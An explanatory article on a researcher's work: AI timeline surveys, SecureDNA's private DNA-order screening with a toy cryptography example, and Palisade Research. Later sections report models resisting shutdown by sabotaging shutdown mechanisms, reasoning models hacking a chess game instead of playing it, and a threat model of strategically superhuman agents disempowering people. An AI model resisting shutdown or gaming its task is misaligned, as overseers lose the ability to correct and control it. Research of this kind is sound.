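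One task was to build a website that handles payments, working from specifications without further human help. The respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing this by 2028. In late 2026, AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they can probably already do this task, slightly earlier than the respondents expected.

The respondents put the hardest mathematical tasks much later. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem by 2050, then 27 years away, with the Millennium Prize problems as an example. These are seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The 2050 date was the latest for any of the 39 tasks. The respondents put AI that routinely proves publishable theorems in 2045, and thought AI would write a bestselling novel long before that.

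If a forecast gives even odds by a certain date, the event could easily happen earlier. AI could also succeed early at some tasks without reaching HLMI, which requires every task. The respondents expected AI to manage another of the six slow tasks, installing the electrical wiring in a new house, around 2040.

A newer ESPAI seems to be unpublished. Grace wrote in October 2025 that AI Impacts had run another survey in 2024, with "results coming soon!", but no new posts had appeared on its blog when the feed was last updated in April 2026.

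Other groups have asked similar questions more recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this sooner, by 2028.

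## What was the work at SecureDNA and Palisade Research?

At SecureDNA, Weinstein-Raun helped write software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the order or the list. He is a senior researcher at Palisade Research, where he has co-written a study of how AI models respond to being shut down. He has argued in public that people worried about AI should watch for skill at strategy more than for general intelligence.

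### Screening DNA orders

A biologist can order a piece of DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes and ships it. The same service could help somebody build a pathogen, so many companies screen their orders. The usual method looks for similarities to known hazards and turns up many harmless matches, which experts have to review by hand.

SecureDNA, run by a Swiss foundation, launched in late 2022 as a free, automatic alternative. Its developers removed entries that also occur in harmless organisms. The MIT Media Lab, where some of them work, describes the result as accurate enough to need no human review. The developers tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. They took no government money because they wanted the system to be acceptable in every country.

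Some laboratories have good reasons, such as vaccine research, to order dangerous sequences. A laboratory's biosafety officer can sign a digital permission that covers only what the laboratory may work with. Whenever somebody uses the permission, the system notifies the officer, the head of the laboratory and the institution's legal contact.

The project credits nine people, including Weinstein-Raun, with writing the software, and others with the cryptographic analysis. The credits don't show which parts of the code he wrote. His dates at SecureDNA aren't public, but a paper from October 2024 lists the SecureDNA Foundation as his affiliation.

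### Comparing two secrets

A company's DNA order may reveal a product it hasn't patented yet, so the company doesn't want to show the sequence to an outside screener. The screener also wants to keep its list of hazards private, because someone could use it to cause harm. In 2024 SecureDNA's list contained only publicly known hazards, so hiding it was mostly preparation for threats that might be added later.

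SecureDNA scrambles both sides with a secret key and compares the results. It divides the key among several computers, called key servers. The genomes of most known organisms are public, so if scrambling required only a public formula, anyone who got hold of the scrambled list could run the formula on those genomes and see what matched.

For a toy version with small numbers, suppose the order contains the word BANANA, which a public formula turns into 3. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The secret key is 5, but no computer holds it because it is split between two key servers, one with 2 and the other with 3.

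1. The person who maintains the list has already put BANANA through the key servers. Its code is 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13, so the database contains a 13 and no trace of the word.
2. The customer's computer picks a random number, say 2, and calculates 3² = 9. It sends the 9 to both key servers. This step is called blinding, because a different random number would have given a different result, and the servers can't tell what the 9 stands for.
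3. One server calculates 9², which leaves 12. The other calculates 9³, which leaves 16. Both send back their answers.
4. The customer's computer multiplies 12 by 16 to get 192, which leaves 8. This equals 9⁵, so the full key has done its work although nobody put it together.
5. The computer removes the blinding by calculating 8⁶, which leaves 13. (Powers repeat every eleven steps in this system, and 2 × 6 is one more than 11, so a sixth power undoes a square.)
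6. It sends the 13 to the database, which finds a match, and the system refuses the order.

In general, if *H*(*x*) is the number for a piece of DNA *x*, *k* is the key and *r* is the random number, the customer sends *H*(*x*)ʳ, gets back *H*(*x*)ʳᵏ, and takes the *r*-th root to find *H*(*x*)ᵏ. The database holds only values of the form *H*(*x*)ᵏ. The customer never sends it the DNA sequence or sees the list.

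Anyone could break the toy version by hand, but the real one uses numbers so large that working backwards is infeasible with any known method on today's computers. It also divides the key more cleverly, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. When two servers are required, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each server gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point could belong to a line that crosses at any height. With a more complicated curve, the designers can require more servers. The MIT Media Lab writes that even hacking several servers would uncover nothing, which is true as long as fewer servers are hacked than the design requires.

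### When a key server gives a wrong answer

The procedure above assumes that every key server calculates correctly. If one doesn't, because of a fault or a dishonest insider, the final code is meaningless. Weinstein-Raun is one of twenty authors, listed alphabetically, of a paper that addresses this problem. The others include Shamir and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA encryption.

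Servers can prove mathematically that each answer is right, but the proofs add a lot of computation. *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, by Baum, Berlips and colleagues, presents a check that needs less computation and also works in the toy system. The customer's computer starts with a published pair of numbers, 2 and 9, where 9 is the remainder 2⁵ leaves. It raises both to a random power, say the third, to get a new, secret pair, 8 and 16. Raising 8 to the key, 5, must then leave 16, so the computer has the right answer for 8 without having the key.

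It then adds one extra query to the real one. The real query is 3, and the extra one is 18, because 18 × 3 leaves 8. The correct answers are 13 for the real query and 3 for the extra one, and their product, 39, leaves the expected 16. If a dishonest server had changed the 13 to 12, the product would have left 13, and the computer would have detected the error. Each query has its own blinding, so the server can't work out how to change two answers to make the errors cancel.

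One extra query is enough to check a batch of any size. In the team's tests, the check added less than 5% to the computation, and SecureDNA now uses it. The proof that the check works depends on a new assumption about how hard a certain calculation is. Baum and colleagues give evidence for the assumption and describe a slightly slower version of the check that doesn't need it.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues later analysed SecureDNA's protocols and found weaknesses, and SecureDNA adopted the fix they recommended.

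### Palisade Research

Weinstein-Raun's start date at Palisade is not public. The bibliography site csauthors.net lists a September 2025 paper that came out of Palisade's work. The latest dated evidence of his job there is from July 2026, when the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) listed him among its contributors as a member of Palisade.

His duties aren't public either. Palisade Research's job advert *Senior AI Researcher*, for a post with nearly the same title as his, lists leading projects, reviewing other people's experiments, mentoring researchers and writing code. That work would suit an engineer with his background, but his own job may be different.

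Palisade mostly demonstrates AI risks to policymakers and the public, according to a talk by its research lead (Volkov, in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*). In February 2025 it reported that some reasoning models, told to win against a chess program, often hacked the game instead of playing it. That November it reported that GPT-5 had finished 25th in an elite hacking competition, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. It also offered prizes for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, and gave awards to nine of the 295 entries.

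Weinstein-Raun co-authored Palisade's shutdown study, which found that some AI models sometimes resist being turned off. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that such tests show little about cases where real harm is at stake.

Some readers took the study to mean that Palisade thought the models wanted to live. Weinstein-Raun, who posts on the forum LessWrong as benwr, replied that a "survival drive" was only one hypothesis, which the team mostly found unconvincing. They had tested it because of an old argument in AI safety that almost any goal is easier to achieve if you still exist, so a capable system might protect itself without caring about survival as such. He defended the word "sabotage", writing that software fails in many ways but rarely disables a shutdown mechanism without being told to. He also pointed out that Palisade's code was public, so sceptics could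 run their own versions.

### Strategy as the dangerous skill

In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post from early 2025, Weinstein-Raun asked when humanity should be considered to have lost control of its future to AI agents. He thinks the usual milestones are badly suited to that question, including high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor, which he had helped AI Impacts ask thousands of researchers about.

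He objects that these milestones require skills that don't matter. An AI that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a person to do it. Similarly, an AI with money could hire an electrician to wire a new house, which the 2023 survey's respondents put among the slowest tasks for AI to learn. If he is right, AI could become dangerous well before machines can do everything.

He proposes to watch instead for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning agents that are better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of top chief executives, military officers and heads of government, such as predicting what people and organisations will do, building coalitions, and gathering resources for a plan that takes years. He expects existential risk from AI to arise soon after agents reach the human level at this, but not before.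 To build strategically superhuman agents safely, people would have to give them goals compatible with human interests or understand and limit what they can do. If somebody builds one without either protection, people will from then on be "more like pawns than players", even if nothing terrible happens that day.

He admits that the new milestone is about as vague as the old ones. One commenter argued that people will use AI too, so the best human groups will keep improving and AI agents might never overtake them. Weinstein-Raun agreed that this was possible but wasn't very hopeful, because an AI could copy most of the methods that make people more effective. He made an exception for changes to people themselves, such as brain implants.

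Another commenter pointed out that a small, badly behaved agent on a laptop wouldn't doom anybody. The reply was that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, because the term covers what an agent can do in its actual situation, including its money and access. The commenter guessed that even the most strategically capable groups of people aren't very powerful without a lot of resources, but agreed that an AI with superior strategy and $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage".

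The reply rescues the definition but makes the milestone harder to use. A laboratory can't show that a model is below the threshold by testing the model alone, since the same model might cross it after a company gives it a budget and a staff. But the reply also draws attention to something people can control, which is how much power they give a model. Weinstein-Raun is especially afraid of projects to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents, because those jobs come with power.

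Palisade's mission is close to this view. Palisade Research aims to help people avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents".

### Does Palisade go looking for alarming results?

The LessWrong user 1a3orn summed up Palisade's method as a short computer program: think of an experiment, keep changing it until the result looks scary, then publish. The critic accepted that Palisade might still report each result honestly, but argued that readers will get a distorted picture if researchers try many set-ups and keep the frightening ones.

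A Palisade employee who joined in November 2024 called the description close but wrong in an important way. The employee wrote that Palisade publishes what is interesting or surprising, and would have published a result that weakened its case. It looks for things that current models can do, that matter to its account of how AI could take over, and that non-experts will understand and feel. Staff used to show visitors an AI solving a graduate-level maths problem, but the visitors couldn't follow it and weren't impressed. Staff switched to a simple cipher that visitors first tried to solve themselves. People were often astonished, and stopped objecting that AI can't really think.

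The critic answered that nearly everything Palisade had published before 2025 was a scary story with little connection to AI agents. The employee said this was about right, and that the organisation had started out making "scary demos" and testing hacking ability but was moving away from the demos. Palisade's list of publications supports both accounts. Of the eight items from before 2025, only a trap for detecting AI hackers is clearly about autonomous AI, while nearly all the research since then is about agents. The list also includes a partly reassuring result from February 2025, when a project with the research institute RAND found that one type of extra training probably wouldn't make a model a better laboratory assistant.

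Volkov's talk describes how Palisade stores its data and has results traced independently. These practices should catch mistakes in what it publishes, but they don't answer a complaint about which experiments it runs. The employee wrote openly that staff choose experiments by going through the argument for AI risk, finding the steps that listeners doubt, and looking for a real example of each. Most of the results wouldn't change the staff's minds. If models couldn't copy themselves effectively in 2026, for example, Palisade would expect them to succeed in a later year.

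A search of this kind can show that a behaviour is possible, which is useful when people doubt that it can happen. It is a poor way to measure how common the behaviour is, because the researchers were looking for cases where it occurs.
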